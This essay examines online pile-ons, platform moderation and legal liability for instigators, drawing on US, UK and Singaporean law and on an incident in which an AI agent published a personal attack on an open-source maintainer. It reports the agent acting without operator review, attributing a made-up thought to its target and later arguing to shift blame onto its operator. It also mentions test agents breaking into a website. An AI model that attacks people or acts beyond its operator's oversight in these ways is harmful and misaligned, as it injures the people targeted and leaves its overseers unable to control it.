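Removing an accusation is the obvious response when it includes someone's home address or breaks another clear rule. It is a poor response when the claim may be true, because a moderator usually can't find out, for example, what a housing clerk did with tenants' complaints. Removal may also come too late, as the number of people who saw harassing posts on Reddit suggests, and it doesn't undo the opinions readers have already formed.

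Limiting a post's spread is less drastic than removing it. X can exclude a post that breaks its harassment rules from search results, trends and recommendations, or stop people from liking, replying to and sharing it, so that fewer new people find it. Even a small reduction could shrink a pile-on considerably if each participant has been drawing in nearly one other person on average.

X lists these measures as penalties for posts that break its rules, so they wouldn't normally apply to an accusation that doesn't break them. A platform could instead slow any post about a named private person that was spreading unusually fast, giving people time to check it. That would have helped Mallinson. It would also delay a true warning about a dangerous landlord, and users might not know that the platform had intervened.

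### Helping the target

The target can act without anyone deciding whether the accusation was fair. YouTube lets creators block individual commenters, filter chosen words and hold comments for review. Holding comments protects a creator from an audience, but the creator or a friend still has to read the abuse later. Closing replies altogether also removes supportive messages, including the kind of objection that made abuse seem less deserved in Blackwell and colleagues' experiment.

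Targets of a large pile-on cannot keep up by reporting abuse one item at a time. At the peak, the women who resigned from Twitter's Trust and Safety Council would have needed 11 hours to deal with 20 minutes of notifications, at ten seconds each. Targets interviewed by the ADL called single-item reporting a bottleneck, and the ADL proposed stronger blocking tools and letting users appoint friends as co-moderators. A tool that blocked everyone who had shared a particular post would be faster, but it would also block people who had shared it to defend the target.

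Many creators expect little from the platform itself. Zhong and colleagues interviewed 19 YouTubers about how they dealt with abuse. The creators used the report button but didn't find it useful or rely on it for support, though reporting could be cathartic even when it achieved nothing. They depended more on YouTube's moderation tools, on being careful about what they shared, and on the influence of other creators. Nineteen people can't represent everyone on YouTube, and targets without a channel, such as a housing clerk, don't have influential fellow creators to ask for help.

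The interviewees also had to manage well-meaning fans who demanded too much attention, which the researchers call "needy follower overload". A filter that looks for insults would not catch these fans' messages, but one that responds to volume might, and the target would not have to accuse anyone of malice. The 2026 work on user-adaptive filtering also suggests adjusting a filter to the person who uses it.

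Punishing the senders is probably less effective against a pile-on than its public support suggests. In the surveys by Schoenebeck and colleagues, people generally rated banning users highly as a remedy, but less highly for doxxing and the sharing of sexual photos without consent. The lower ratings seem sensible, since a ban doesn't make private material private again. A ban also does little for the target if 900 other attackers still have their accounts.

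### Criticism of powerful people

Tools that stop a crowd from reaching a housing clerk can also protect a corrupt minister. Facebook raises this problem at the start of its slides, noting that large groups who direct messages at one person may be engaged in activism. For example, a campaign asking a chief executive to recall a dangerous product would produce the same surge of messages from strangers as a pile-on.

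The platforms deal with this mainly through exceptions. YouTube may allow harsh content in debates about senior officials and the heads of major multinational companies. Facebook's staff rated attacks on companies and governments as having the lowest impact, and Meta removes only severe attacks on public figures, plus some in which the person is tagged. These exceptions work when the target is both powerful and famous, but less well when he is a landlord who controls the homes of 300 families and has never been in the news. On Facebook he might count as a private adult, although the exception for business reviews should protect many of his tenants' complaints.

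Crowds can also misuse reporting tools. In what Facebook calls mass reporting, a group files complaints against someone to get their posts removed. A powerful person's supporters could do this to a critic, and agents would make it easier to write many complaints that don't look alike. A platform that removes posts based on the number of reports would reward this behaviour.

The objection is much stronger against removing or slowing posts than against filtering a target's messages. If a minister mutes 10,000 strangers, those strangers can still criticise the minister to everyone else. The minister may miss some legitimate complaints, which matters for an official whose job includes hearing them, but the public debate continues. When an accusation might be true, it therefore makes sense to start with the target's own settings and be cautious about restricting the post.

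### An accusation on a self-made site

The agent MJ Rathbun published its post on a website it had built from files hosted by GitHub. The rules of Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit and Twitch didn't apply to the site, so those companies could have acted only on links to it or on what their users wrote about it. Matplotlib's maintainers could moderate their project's discussions but couldn't edit the agent's site.

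GitHub bans accounts registered by bots and requires the person creating an account to be human, according to a May 2026 version of its terms quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of companies' terms. Account holders are responsible for everything posted under their accounts, and may have one free machine account in addition to a personal one. GitHub's corporate terms define a machine account as one that an individual human registers and accepts the terms for. These versions were published or recorded after the attack, so the wording in force that February may have differed.

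GitHub's terms allow an agent to use the site if a person opened the account and takes responsibility for it. The agent MJ Rathbun claimed to have deployed itself, but nobody has established who registered its account. If its operator did, the account may have complied with the terms. The limit on free machine accounts could hinder someone who wanted to run a hundred agents under separate accounts, but it wouldn't limit how many people one agent can accuse.

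GitHub's acceptable use policies also require users who gather personal information from its service to secure it and respond promptly to complaints and removal requests. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had searched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and contributions, so Shambaugh might have had grounds for a removal request if that material counts as personal information. The request would probably have gone to the agent, whose operator had told it to answer people without checking with the operator first.

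GitHub doesn't seem to have said publicly whether anyone reported the attack or what it decided. The account was still submitting code to other projects after the apology, so GitHub had evidently not suspended it by then. The company may have found no violation, or nobody may have reported the attack.

Penalties designed for people may also work badly on agents. On YouTube, a first offence usually gets a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course and doesn't break the same rule again. An agent could presumably complete the course without changing its behaviour. A useful warning would have to reach the operator, who can rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off.

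Hosts could look for accounts that accuse hundreds of unrelated individuals, a pattern much rarer among people than among AI agents. A program could detect this by counting how many private people each account has accused, even if every post looked reasonable and had few readers. It would also flag court reporters and consumer advocates, so a high count should lead to human review rather than automatic removal.

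### Labelling agents and tracing operators

A label could tell readers that an agent wrote a post, and ideally whether a human had approved it. MJ Rathbun's website already had one, but some readers still took the agent's side, and the label didn't name the operator. A label could also disappear when a chatbot summarised the post or someone shared a screenshot.

Labels can be wrong in both directions. An operator can remove one to make an agent seem human, and many humans have posed as agents on Moltbook. Platforms could add labels themselves when an account posts through automated tools, but many people use such tools to schedule posts they wrote by hand. A missing label would then suggest, but not prove, that a human wrote the post.

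Tracing an agent requires a link between it and a person who can control it. GitHub's machine accounts are a starting point, because a human has to accept the terms. A stronger version would require the platform to verify the operator's contact details, keep them private and forward urgent complaints. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator on the first day without learning who it was. Practice is far from this standard; on Moltbook, for example, only about 7% of registered agents were human-verified in June 2026.

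Verification can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A whistle-blower might use an agent to publish evidence about an employer, and a database of operators would be an obvious target for that employer's lawyers or for hackers. Limiting verification to agents that can post publicly without approval would affect fewer people, but platforms would need a reliable way to identify those agents.

An operator can avoid a platform's checks by running an open model at home and publishing on a rented server. Complaints would then have to go to the server's hosting company or the domain registrar. Neither can inspect the agent's instructions, and taking down the site wouldn't stop the agent from publishing elsewhere.

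## When the law holds an instigator liable for what a crowd does

Platforms can hide a post or suspend its author, but they don't compensate the target, who usually has to sue for damages. Suing hundreds of strangers, many of them anonymous, is slow and expensive. The person who published the accusation is often easier to find and may have done more than any single follower to cause the harassment. In deciding when such a person is liable, courts and legislators have dealt almost entirely with human instigators.

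A hypothetical case with a human poster helps to compare the rules. A man with 40,000 followers posts, "Helen Marsh manages the Mill Road animal shelter. Since March she has had eleven healthy dogs put down to save money." He heard this from a former volunteer. He doesn't give Marsh's address or suggest that anyone contact her. Over the next two days she receives 300 abusive messages, including four death threats.

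If the story is false, Marsh may have a defamation claim, but that claim concerns the man's own words and the damage to her reputation. Whether he is also legally responsible for threats that other people wrote is a separate and harder question.

### The free choices of the crowd

Each person who threatened Marsh chose to do so. Lawyers call this an intervening act, a third person's free choice that may break the legal link between someone's conduct and a later harm.

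English criminal law generally does not treat a person as having caused what another adult freely and knowingly chooses to do. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who then injected himself and died. Because the man was an adult who had made a free and informed choice, Kennedy had not, in law, administered the drug. The people who threatened Marsh also chose freely, and they had much less excuse than the man who injected himself.

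Civil courts are more flexible. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law on torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue), someone who acts carelessly can still be liable for harm caused by a third person's misconduct if the risk of that misconduct is what made the act careless. For example, someone who hands a gun to a violent drunk can't escape liability just because the drunk chose to fire it.

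That rule suits large audiences rather well, because the man could foresee that some of his 40,000 followers would threaten Marsh, even though he could not foresee which ones.

But foreseeability alone would also create liability for accurate reporting that angers readers. Claimants therefore generally have to prove something more about the speech itself, and much more in the United States.

### Incitement in American law

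The main American rule comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating crime as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

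The post about Marsh might meet the likelihood requirement, but it meets none of the others. The man advocated nothing, and there is no sign that he was trying to produce threats. Imminence is also hard to show because people may read a post days after it goes up. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court held that a protester's shout about taking the street "later" amounted at most to a call for illegal action at some indefinite time.

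The word "lawless" limits the test, because one rude message to a stranger is usually legal in the United States. Even if the man had asked his followers to tell Marsh what they thought of her, he might not have been advocating anything unlawful. The test also doesn't depend on how many such messages she would receive.

The facts of *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) are closer to a pile-on. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Organisers posted watchers outside the shops, then read out at meetings the names of Black customers who had broken the boycott and printed them in a local paper. Charles Evers, an official of the civil rights organisation NAACP, said in a speech that boycott breakers would get their necks broken. Some of the people named suffered violence, including shots fired into a house. The merchants sued and won about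 $1.25 million in the Mississippi courts.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. People who had committed violence could be liable for the harm it caused, but the organisers were not liable merely because they belonged to the same movement or published the names. Evers would have been liable if he had authorised, directed or ratified particular unlawful acts, or if his speech had incited imminent ones. The violence in the record came weeks or months after the speech.

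The organisers had accused named people of breaking a norm, in front of an audience that cared about the norm and included some violent members. If the First Amendment protected the organisers, it almost certainly protects the man who wrote about Marsh. He could still lose that protection by what he did next. For example, if he shared a screenshot of one of the death threats with the comment "well deserved", her lawyer could argue that he had ratified the threat.

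American courts have occasionally held that an accusation was a threat because violence had followed similar accusations. In the early 1990s, anti-abortion activists circulated "wanted"-style posters of several doctors, and gunmen then murdered three of them. Another group later published similar posters accusing other doctors of crimes against humanity. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a federal appeals court held by six votes to five that the later posters were threats, because the doctors on them knew what had happened to the doctors on the earlier posters. This reasoning could apply to an instigator whose posts were known to have been followed by violence, but a single post about an animal shelter has no such record.

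The Supreme Court addressed the speaker's state of mind in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer, some of which frightened her, and Colorado convicted him of stalking. The Court held that the prosecution had to show he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take his messages as threats. The decision concerns people who send threats, so it would apply to the four who threatened Marsh. But the Court also said that incitement requires intent, a higher standard than recklessness. Someone who knows that their followers tend to threaten people, and posts an accusation anyway, may be reckless without inciting anyone.

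Courts have not settled how far this reasoning applies when a victim sues for negligence. During a 2016 protest in Baton Rouge, an unidentified person threw a hard object that badly injured a police officer, who sued the protest's organiser, DeRay Mckesson. A federal appeals court let the negligence claim proceed shortly before the *Counterman* decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that *Counterman* had made clear that negligence is too low a standard for punishing speech. Her statement isn't binding, but it is a strong hint about how the justices might treat a suit against someone whose post merely made harassment more likely.

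### Gersh v. Anglin

Tanya Gersh's case shows how an instigator can become liable despite these protections. Gersh, who is Jewish, was an estate agent in Whitefish, Montana. In late 2016 she discussed the sale of a building with its owner, Sherry Spencer, whose son Richard was a well-known white nationalist. The two women disagree about whether Gersh was helping Spencer or threatening her. In December, Sherry Spencer accused Gersh in an online post of pressuring her to sell.

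Andrew Anglin, the publisher of the neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer, took up the accusation the next day. Over the following months he published about 30 posts about Gersh, which included telephone numbers, email addresses and social media accounts for her and people close to her, including her 12-year-old son. Anglin asked his readers whether they were ready for an old-fashioned "troll storm" and suggested that anyone in the area visit her in person. He also told them not to use or threaten violence. By the time Gersh sued him in April 2017, she and her family had received more than 700 hostile messages, and some callers had played the sound of gunshots.

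Gersh sued for invasion of privacy, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of a Montana law against intimidation. Anglin replied that the First Amendment protected his posts. In November 2018, federal judge Dana Christensen refused to dismiss the case. American law gives less protection to speech on purely private matters than to speech on matters of public concern, and Gersh was a private citizen in a dispute over a building. Christensen found it plausible that Anglin had exploited his readers' hatred of Jews to further a personal campaign against her. The ruling rested on the difference between public and private concern and did not establish that a call for a troll storm meets the *Brandenburg* test.

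A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Anglin would normally have had a chance to contest them later. He refused to travel to the United States to give evidence, his lawyers withdrew, and the court entered a default against him. In August 2019, Christensen ordered him to pay about $14 million, including $10 million in punitive damages, and to take down the posts. Three years later Anglin had still not paid, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest.

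The judgment is weaker as a precedent than its size suggests, because no jury heard Anglin's side and no appeal court reviewed the First Amendment ruling. The same is true of a judgment for more than $700,000 that Taylor Dumpson won in Washington in 2019, in another case Anglin did not defend. He had urged his readers to troll her when she became the first Black woman to lead American University's student government.

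Still, a court would probably have held Anglin liable after a full trial, because the crowd's free choices are a weak defense for an instigator who asked for the conduct that followed. The *Restatement* also makes a person liable for ordering or inducing conduct that they know, or should know, would be a tort if they did it themselves. Anglin asked for a campaign of harassment, told his readers how to reach the target, and kept going for months while the messages arrived.

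The man who wrote about Marsh did none of this. He published one post, which did not give her contact details or ask readers to do anything. Whether a shelter kills healthy dogs to save money is also arguably a matter of public concern, especially if the public funds it. Marsh could sue him for defamation if the story was false. Under current American case law, she would probably lose a claim to hold him liable for the threats.

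### Making influencers answer for their followers

One scholarly proposal would hold influencers liable for torts their followers commit. The proposal is attractive when the followers are anonymous and the influencer profits from the attention. Influencers have also usually seen how their audience behaved before, so they know more about the risk than a stranger could.

There is some precedent for holding an instigator liable for what a crowd does. In 1970, a Los Angeles radio station broadcast the movements of a disc jockey as he drove around the area and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The court reasoned that although the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly, the station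 could easily have foreseen that some young listeners would, and that the First Amendment did not shield the station from liability.

The radio station, however, had invited its listeners to race. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a group of children had attacked a nine-year-old girl in a way that resembled a scene in a television film. NBC hadn't encouraged anyone to imitate the scene, and a California appeals court held that the girl could not recover damages without proof of incitement. An accusation that doesn't call for action is more like the film than the radio contest.

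The two ways to justify influencer liability both have problems. One is to treat influencers like employers, who must pay for many of the torts their employees commit at work. But an employer chooses its staff, gives them orders and can dismiss them, while an influencer may not know who the followers are. The other is to hold influencers liable for negligence when they should have expected harassment. This would oblige anyone with an unpleasant audience to be careful about criticising people, even when the criticism was accurate. A critic's enemies could also pose as fans and send threats to get the critic sued.

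A narrower rule would apply only to influencers who know that followers are harassing someone and continue to post about that person without good reason. Under this rule, the man wouldn't be liable for his first post about Marsh, but he might be if she showed him the death threats and he posted the accusation again the next day. Even this rule would have to satisfy *Counterman*, because continuing despite a known risk is recklessness, which falls short of the intent that incitement requires.

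### Singapore's offending reaction

Singapore's Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025. The Act defines 13 kinds of online harm, including "online instigation of disproportionate harm", which applies to people who set a crowd on someone. In *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam* (2025), Minister of State Rahayu Mahzam equated this harm with "cancel campaigns".

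The definition reproduced in LawPlayer's *Section 19 — Online instigation of disproportionate harm* starts with a statement that "tends to instigate" the public, or a section of it, to act or not act in response to something a person allegedly said or did. Under the Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), to instigate is to "actively suggest, support, stimulate or encourage" an act or omission. Because a tendency is enough, nobody has to prove what the speaker intended. Omissions count too, so the definition could cover a statement that leads customers to avoid someone's business.

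The reaction must increase the target's risk of harm. Since an increased risk is enough, a target could in principle get help before the first threat arrives. The definition also covers statements that turn the public against someone for what an associate did. The Act gives the example of a father who faces a backlash over his son's highly offensive behaviour.

Finally, the reaction or the resulting harm must be out of proportion to the wrong. The Commissioner of Online Safety, who administers the scheme, may consider whether the reaction would be a crime, how severe the harm is, whether the person really did what the statement alleges, and whether the alleged conduct was a reasonable expression of opinion on a public issue. American courts concentrate on the speaker's words and purpose, whereas section 19 requires comparing the wrong with the reaction to it. Many people object to pile-ons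 because the reaction is disproportionate.

The section does not apply when the instigated act is voting, taking part in political activity, calling for a political office holder or member of parliament to lose their post, or writing to a politician or public body about a matter of public interest. A campaign for a minister's resignation is therefore exempt, while one for a shelter manager's dismissal is exempt only if it counts as political activity.

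Whether the post about Marsh falls under section 19 depends mostly on the word "instigate". The man didn't suggest or encourage anything, but a vivid accusation made to 40,000 animal lovers might "stimulate" them to act. The word "actively" counts against that reading. The Commissioner can interpret a statement in its context, so the result might change if his followers had attacked several people he had previously named.

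If the post did count as instigation, its truth would not necessarily excuse him. Death threats are a disproportionate response even to someone who has killed eleven healthy dogs. Truth would matter more for milder reactions. If donors stopped giving to the shelter, their response might be proportionate to a true story, but hardly to a false one.

The definition might also cover someone who shared the man's post with a larger audience, because under the Bill, posting a link to material counts as communicating it.

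### Orders, lawsuits and combined messages

Section 19 gives the Commissioner grounds to intervene but does not make instigation a crime. The Commissioner can, for example, order the author or a website's administrator to remove the post, or order a large platform to show it to fewer people. Disobeying an order is an offence. The Commissioner needs only a "reason to suspect" that the harm occurred, and the victim's report alone may be enough.

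These powers depend heavily on how a post is classified. Under the Bill as introduced, if a statement merely harms someone's reputation, the Commissioner could only order the publication of a reply. If the same statement also counts as instigation, the Commissioner can have it removed. Someone who objects to an accusation therefore has a good reason to describe it as instigation.

A victim could also sue under a matching tort. LawPlayer's *Section 87 — Tort of online instigation of disproportionate harm* repeats most of the definition, but requires a reaction that "would cause harm" instead of one that would increase the risk. The speaker is not liable if they prove that the statement did not cause the victim's loss, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the statement would instigate the act that caused it, or that publishing the statement was reasonable.

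This deals fairly directly with the problem of intervening acts. A speaker can't just point out that the harassers made their own decisions, but must prove that the harassers' reaction was unforeseeable. Edwin Tong said in *Closing Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs* (2025) that courts would still apply the usual rules on whether damage was foreseeable or too remote.

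To decide whether a speaker acted reasonably, a court may consider whether the speaker tried a more proportionate way of dealing with the wrong, had a reasonable basis for the allegation, gave proper context and acted in good faith. The man in the example might have trouble showing that he acted reasonably, because he relied on one former volunteer, didn't ask Marsh for her side, and could have gone to an animal welfare inspector. His case would be much stronger if he had veterinary records to support the story and had first complained to an inspector who ignored him.

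Section 9(4) of the Bill addresses the crowd's messages rather than the original accusation. A message that would not be harassment on its own counts as harassment if it meets the definition when considered together with others. The Commissioner must take account of the number of messages, the period over which people sent them, their nature and the circumstances. The wording does not require the messages to come from one sender, so 300 people who each wrote "shame on you" to Marsh could all be covered. This is a simple answer to a problem that many platform rules have failed to solve, but it could also cover someone who sent one fair criticism without knowing that 299 others had done the same.

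On a literal reading of section 9(4), the original accusation might count as harassment when the Commissioner considers it together with the replies. That would be a bold interpretation, and the accusation would still have to contribute something threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent. According to the Government Gazette, the power to combine messages applies to reports and orders but not to lawsuits against platforms or the administrators of online groups.

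The harassment provisions are already in operation. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) announced that the Online Safety Commission would start on 29 June 2026 with intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing, harassment and stalking. The Ministry's *Am I a victim of online harm?* lists online instigation among eight harms to be added later. The law firm Linklaters also lists the instigation tort among those still to come.

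There is no sign that either has started since. In mid-October 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026) still listed only the first five harms as ones victims could report. The Commission had handled more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. If Marsh lived in Singapore, she could report the messages as harassment, but she couldn't yet rely on section 19 or section 87 against the man who set them off.

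### The argument in Singapore's Parliament

The opposition Workers' Party supported the Bill's aims but thought it gave the Commissioner too much power over legitimate speech. He Ting Ru proposed amendments to protect fair comment on matters of public interest in *Speech on Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025). Her colleague Andre Low explained them in *Speech by Andre Low On Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight* (2025). Under one amendment, a statement would not count as instigation if it related to a matter of public interest.

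Minister of State Rahayu Mahzam replied that an automatic exception would stop the Commissioner from acting at all, whereas the Bill let the Commissioner weigh public interest alongside other factors. Raising an issue in good faith or exposing serious wrongdoing would count in a person's favour. She also said that people could still "call out certain problematic behaviours".

Tong (2025) gave a similar assurance about lawsuits in the *Second Reading Speech of the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill 2025*. The minister said that a post exposing serious misconduct might well be reasonable if it had a legitimate purpose and was proportionate, even if a court might otherwise consider it instigation.

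The government had reason to object to the amendment, which was very broad. Almost any accusation against a business, a school or an animal shelter relates to a matter of public interest, so the exception could have protected a post that openly urged readers to terrorise the manager. But Parliament could have written a narrower exception. For disclosures of private information, Low proposed weighing the public interest in disclosure against the interest in privacy. A similar test for section 19 would have given whistle-blowers firmer protection than a factor that the Commissioner may consider.

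Low also objected to the "reason to suspect" threshold and proposed "reasonable grounds to believe", which would require enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person. Rahayu Mahzam answered that other Singaporean legislation already used the lower threshold and that victims needed quick relief. The lower threshold is reasonable for intimate images, which are usually easy to recognise and do more harm every hour they stay online. The higher one is reasonable when the Commissioner has to judge whether a reaction to an accusation is disproportionate, because that may depend on whether the accusation is true, which can take weeks to find out.

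This makes the dispute over appeals more important. Someone who disagrees with an order can ask the Commissioner to reconsider it, then appeal to a committee whose decision is final. Low pointed out that the minister appoints the panel that the committee's members come from, and proposed a limited right of appeal to the High Court. The government described the committee as independent and kept the arrangement. A critic of a well-connected company might not find that very reassuring, though a judge would at least hear a separate lawsuit under section 87.

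### The offence the Law Commission decided against

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, considered two possible offences aimed at pile-ons and recommended neither. One would have covered people who incite or encourage a group to harass someone, and the other would have covered people who knowingly join a pile-on that nobody has organised. The Commission consulted on the question in 2020 and published its conclusions in *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021).

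It thought existing law could already deal with organisers of harassment. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions, so sending Marsh one message is not enough. But the Act attributes a person's conduct to anyone who aided, abetted, counselled or procured it. An organiser who persuades 300 followers to send one message each may therefore have engaged in a course of conduct even though none of the followers has. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is also an offence to encourage a crime intentionally, or in the belief that someone will commit it.

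Unorganised pile-ons were harder to legislate for. A new offence would have had to define when several messages become a pile-on, and prosecutors would have had to prove that each sender knew about the others. The offence could also have punished someone for harm caused mostly by other people's messages. The Commission preferred a general offence of sending a message likely to cause serious distress, intending to cause it and without a reasonable excuse. A court could then have considered whether the sender knew that the target was already receiving a lot of abuse.

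That reasoning was sensible, but the government later removed part of the basis for it. It put the general offence in its Online Safety Bill, then dropped it in November 2022 after critics argued it would restrict free speech. The Online Safety Act 2023 does make it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, with intent to cause non-trivial harm and without a reasonable excuse. The man who wrote about Marsh would be guilty of this only if he knew the story was untrue and meant to hurt her or someone else likely to see the post.

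He would probably not be guilty of harassment either. He posted only once, and merely accusing someone is very different from counselling or procuring abuse. The Serious Crime Act might apply if he believed that his followers would commit a crime and that his post would encourage them, but this would be very difficult to prove from a two-sentence post about dogs.

An older case suggests that repeated accusations could be riskier for him, at least in a civil court. In 2000, the *Sun* reported that police officers had been demoted for racist remarks after Esther Thomas, a civilian clerk at a London police station, complained. It named her, said where she worked and described her as black, then published readers' angry letters and another article. She received racist hate mail and sued under the 1997 Act. In *Thomas v News Group Newspapers* (2001), the Court of Appeal refused to throw out the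 claim, because the newspaper had arguably provoked a racist reaction that it could have foreseen.

The court stressed that critical reporting is normally lawful even when it distresses its subject, and it decided only that Thomas had an arguable case. But she had one even though the *Sun* had not asked anyone to write to her. Marsh could use the same argument against the man if he kept publishing posts about her after the threats began and gave his followers some irrelevant reason to despise her, such as her race.

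## Who is responsible when the instigator is an agent

American incitement law depends on what the speaker intended, and even the lower standard for threats requires recklessness. When an agent publishes an accusation, the speaker is software, and the human closest to it may not have read the post. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed not to have reviewed the post attacking Scott Shambaugh before it went up. If that is true, no human had considered what the post said or what its readers might do, so nobody had the state of mind that the legal tests require.

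The same gap has appeared in computer crime. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, lawyers mostly doubted that prosecutors could use the federal hacking statute, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. On 4 August, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" under that statute and decided that the user, not the company that built the tool, was gaining access. This suggests that responsibility falls on operators, but the decision concerns a single statute, and Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator denies having asked for an attack.

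Blaming the software has not worked so far. Air Canada tried it after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. Someone attacked by such a firm's agent could presumably sue the firm, but would recover nothing if it had no money.

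### The operator

The operator is the most obvious party to hold responsible, because they chose the agent's goals, gave it a blog and could switch it off. In their defence, the assignment was harmless, and they say they neither wanted the attack nor knew about it. The strength of that defence depends on the standard of fault.

If the operator intended the attack, they are as responsible for the post as someone who dictates a letter is for its contents. Incitement law wouldn't apply, because the post didn't urge readers to do anything unlawful. A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact, but not proof that the operator wanted readers to harass anyone. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably an opinion, and when the agent made up a thought and attributed it to him, it presented the thought as a guess. He might therefore lose a defamation suit even if the operator confessed to ordering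 the post. The housing clerk in the hypothetical case would have a much stronger claim, because the agent in that case falsely accused her of burying complaints.

A public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court has interpreted reckless disregard as having serious doubts about the statement's truth. An operator who never reads a post can't have doubts about it, so this standard gives careless operators an advantage over those who check. Courts make an exception for people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. The message "you respond, dont ask me" might look like deliberate avoidance, but the operator seems to have sent it to save effort, not because they suspected the agent's statements were false.

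A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Shambaugh argues that if the operator wrote the combative soul document, the attack was a predictable result of "negligence / apathy". The operator's conduct gives this argument considerable support. The operator ran an agent instructed not to stand down and to blog frequently, then told it to stop reporting its encounters with people. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent, and the precaution here, reading a 1,100-word post, takes about five minutes.

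The operator's best defense is that nobody had seen an agent do this before. Shambaugh calls the attack the first of its kind, and someone who sets up a coding agent might reasonably worry about bad code rather than a personal attack. That defense is less convincing for an agent with instructions to write publicly about its dealings with strangers. A court could well find the operator negligent about the post. It would be much less likely to hold the operator liable for threats sent by readers, because the Supreme Court has recently hinted that negligence is too low a standard for punishing speech.

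Strict liability would make operators pay for harm even if they were careful, as the owner of an escaped tiger must. On Shambaugh's blog, one commenter compared the operator to someone who left a gun where a monkey could find it. Under this rule, the target wouldn't need the agent's prompts and messages, which only the operator has, to prove fault. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault for defamation, and that limit still applies at least to matters of public concern. Operators could rely on it unless courts decide that text no human wrote or approved isn't protected speech, which is an open question. Strict liability for the crowd's behaviour would be even worse, because an operator whose agent accurately exposed a negligent landlord would have to pay for strangers' threats against him.

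### The six days afterwards

The operator's position became much weaker once the agent reported that its comment was drawing criticism, because they could no longer plead ignorance of what the agent might do. They also had access to the blog, where they later published their own statement, so they could have taken the attack down. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in watching the experiment "to pull the plug".

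Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who knows that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication. The typical case is graffiti on a wall, and it is unsettled how far the rule applies to websites. But the rule fits the operator's conduct in this period fairly well, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the post.

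Leaving the agent running was a separate failure, because it might have attacked someone else. It didn't, so there is no second victim to compensate. If the first post had led readers to threaten Shambaugh, and the operator had watched the agent publish more about him, the operator would have been reckless. That recklessness would be a strong reason for moral blame, but it wouldn't amount to incitement.

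### The agent's argument about its operator

In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces, MJ Rathbun argued that a boss who says "don't do that again" after an employee misbehaves bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand". In most cases, the boss who gave the warning beforehand is less responsible, because that boss took a precaution the other did not.

A more charitable reading of the argument is that a warning in advance shows the boss saw the risk, and someone who sees a risk and goes ahead may be more blameworthy than someone who never thought of it. Recklessness does depend on what a person actually knew, but negligence also covers risks they missed that a reasonable person would have noticed. If ignorance always reduced blame, operators would have a reason to avoid thinking about what their agents might do.

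The agent's comparison to employment is also a poor one, because employers are often liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer warned against them. MJ Rathbun's job included writing about its contributions.

A later correction can reduce blame for what happens next. But the guidance the agent described was to work out issues with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing", which is partly advice about saving money, since model providers charge for text in units called tokens. The guidance did not help Shambaugh while the post remained online.

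### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has barred one version of the argument that the AI is to blame. Someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The legislature passed this rule as AB 316 in September 2025, with a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It became law in October and was in force by the time of the attack on Shambaugh.

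The rule has a limited effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the person suing must still prove every element of their case, and it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation or other people's fault. The enacted version expressly allows such evidence.

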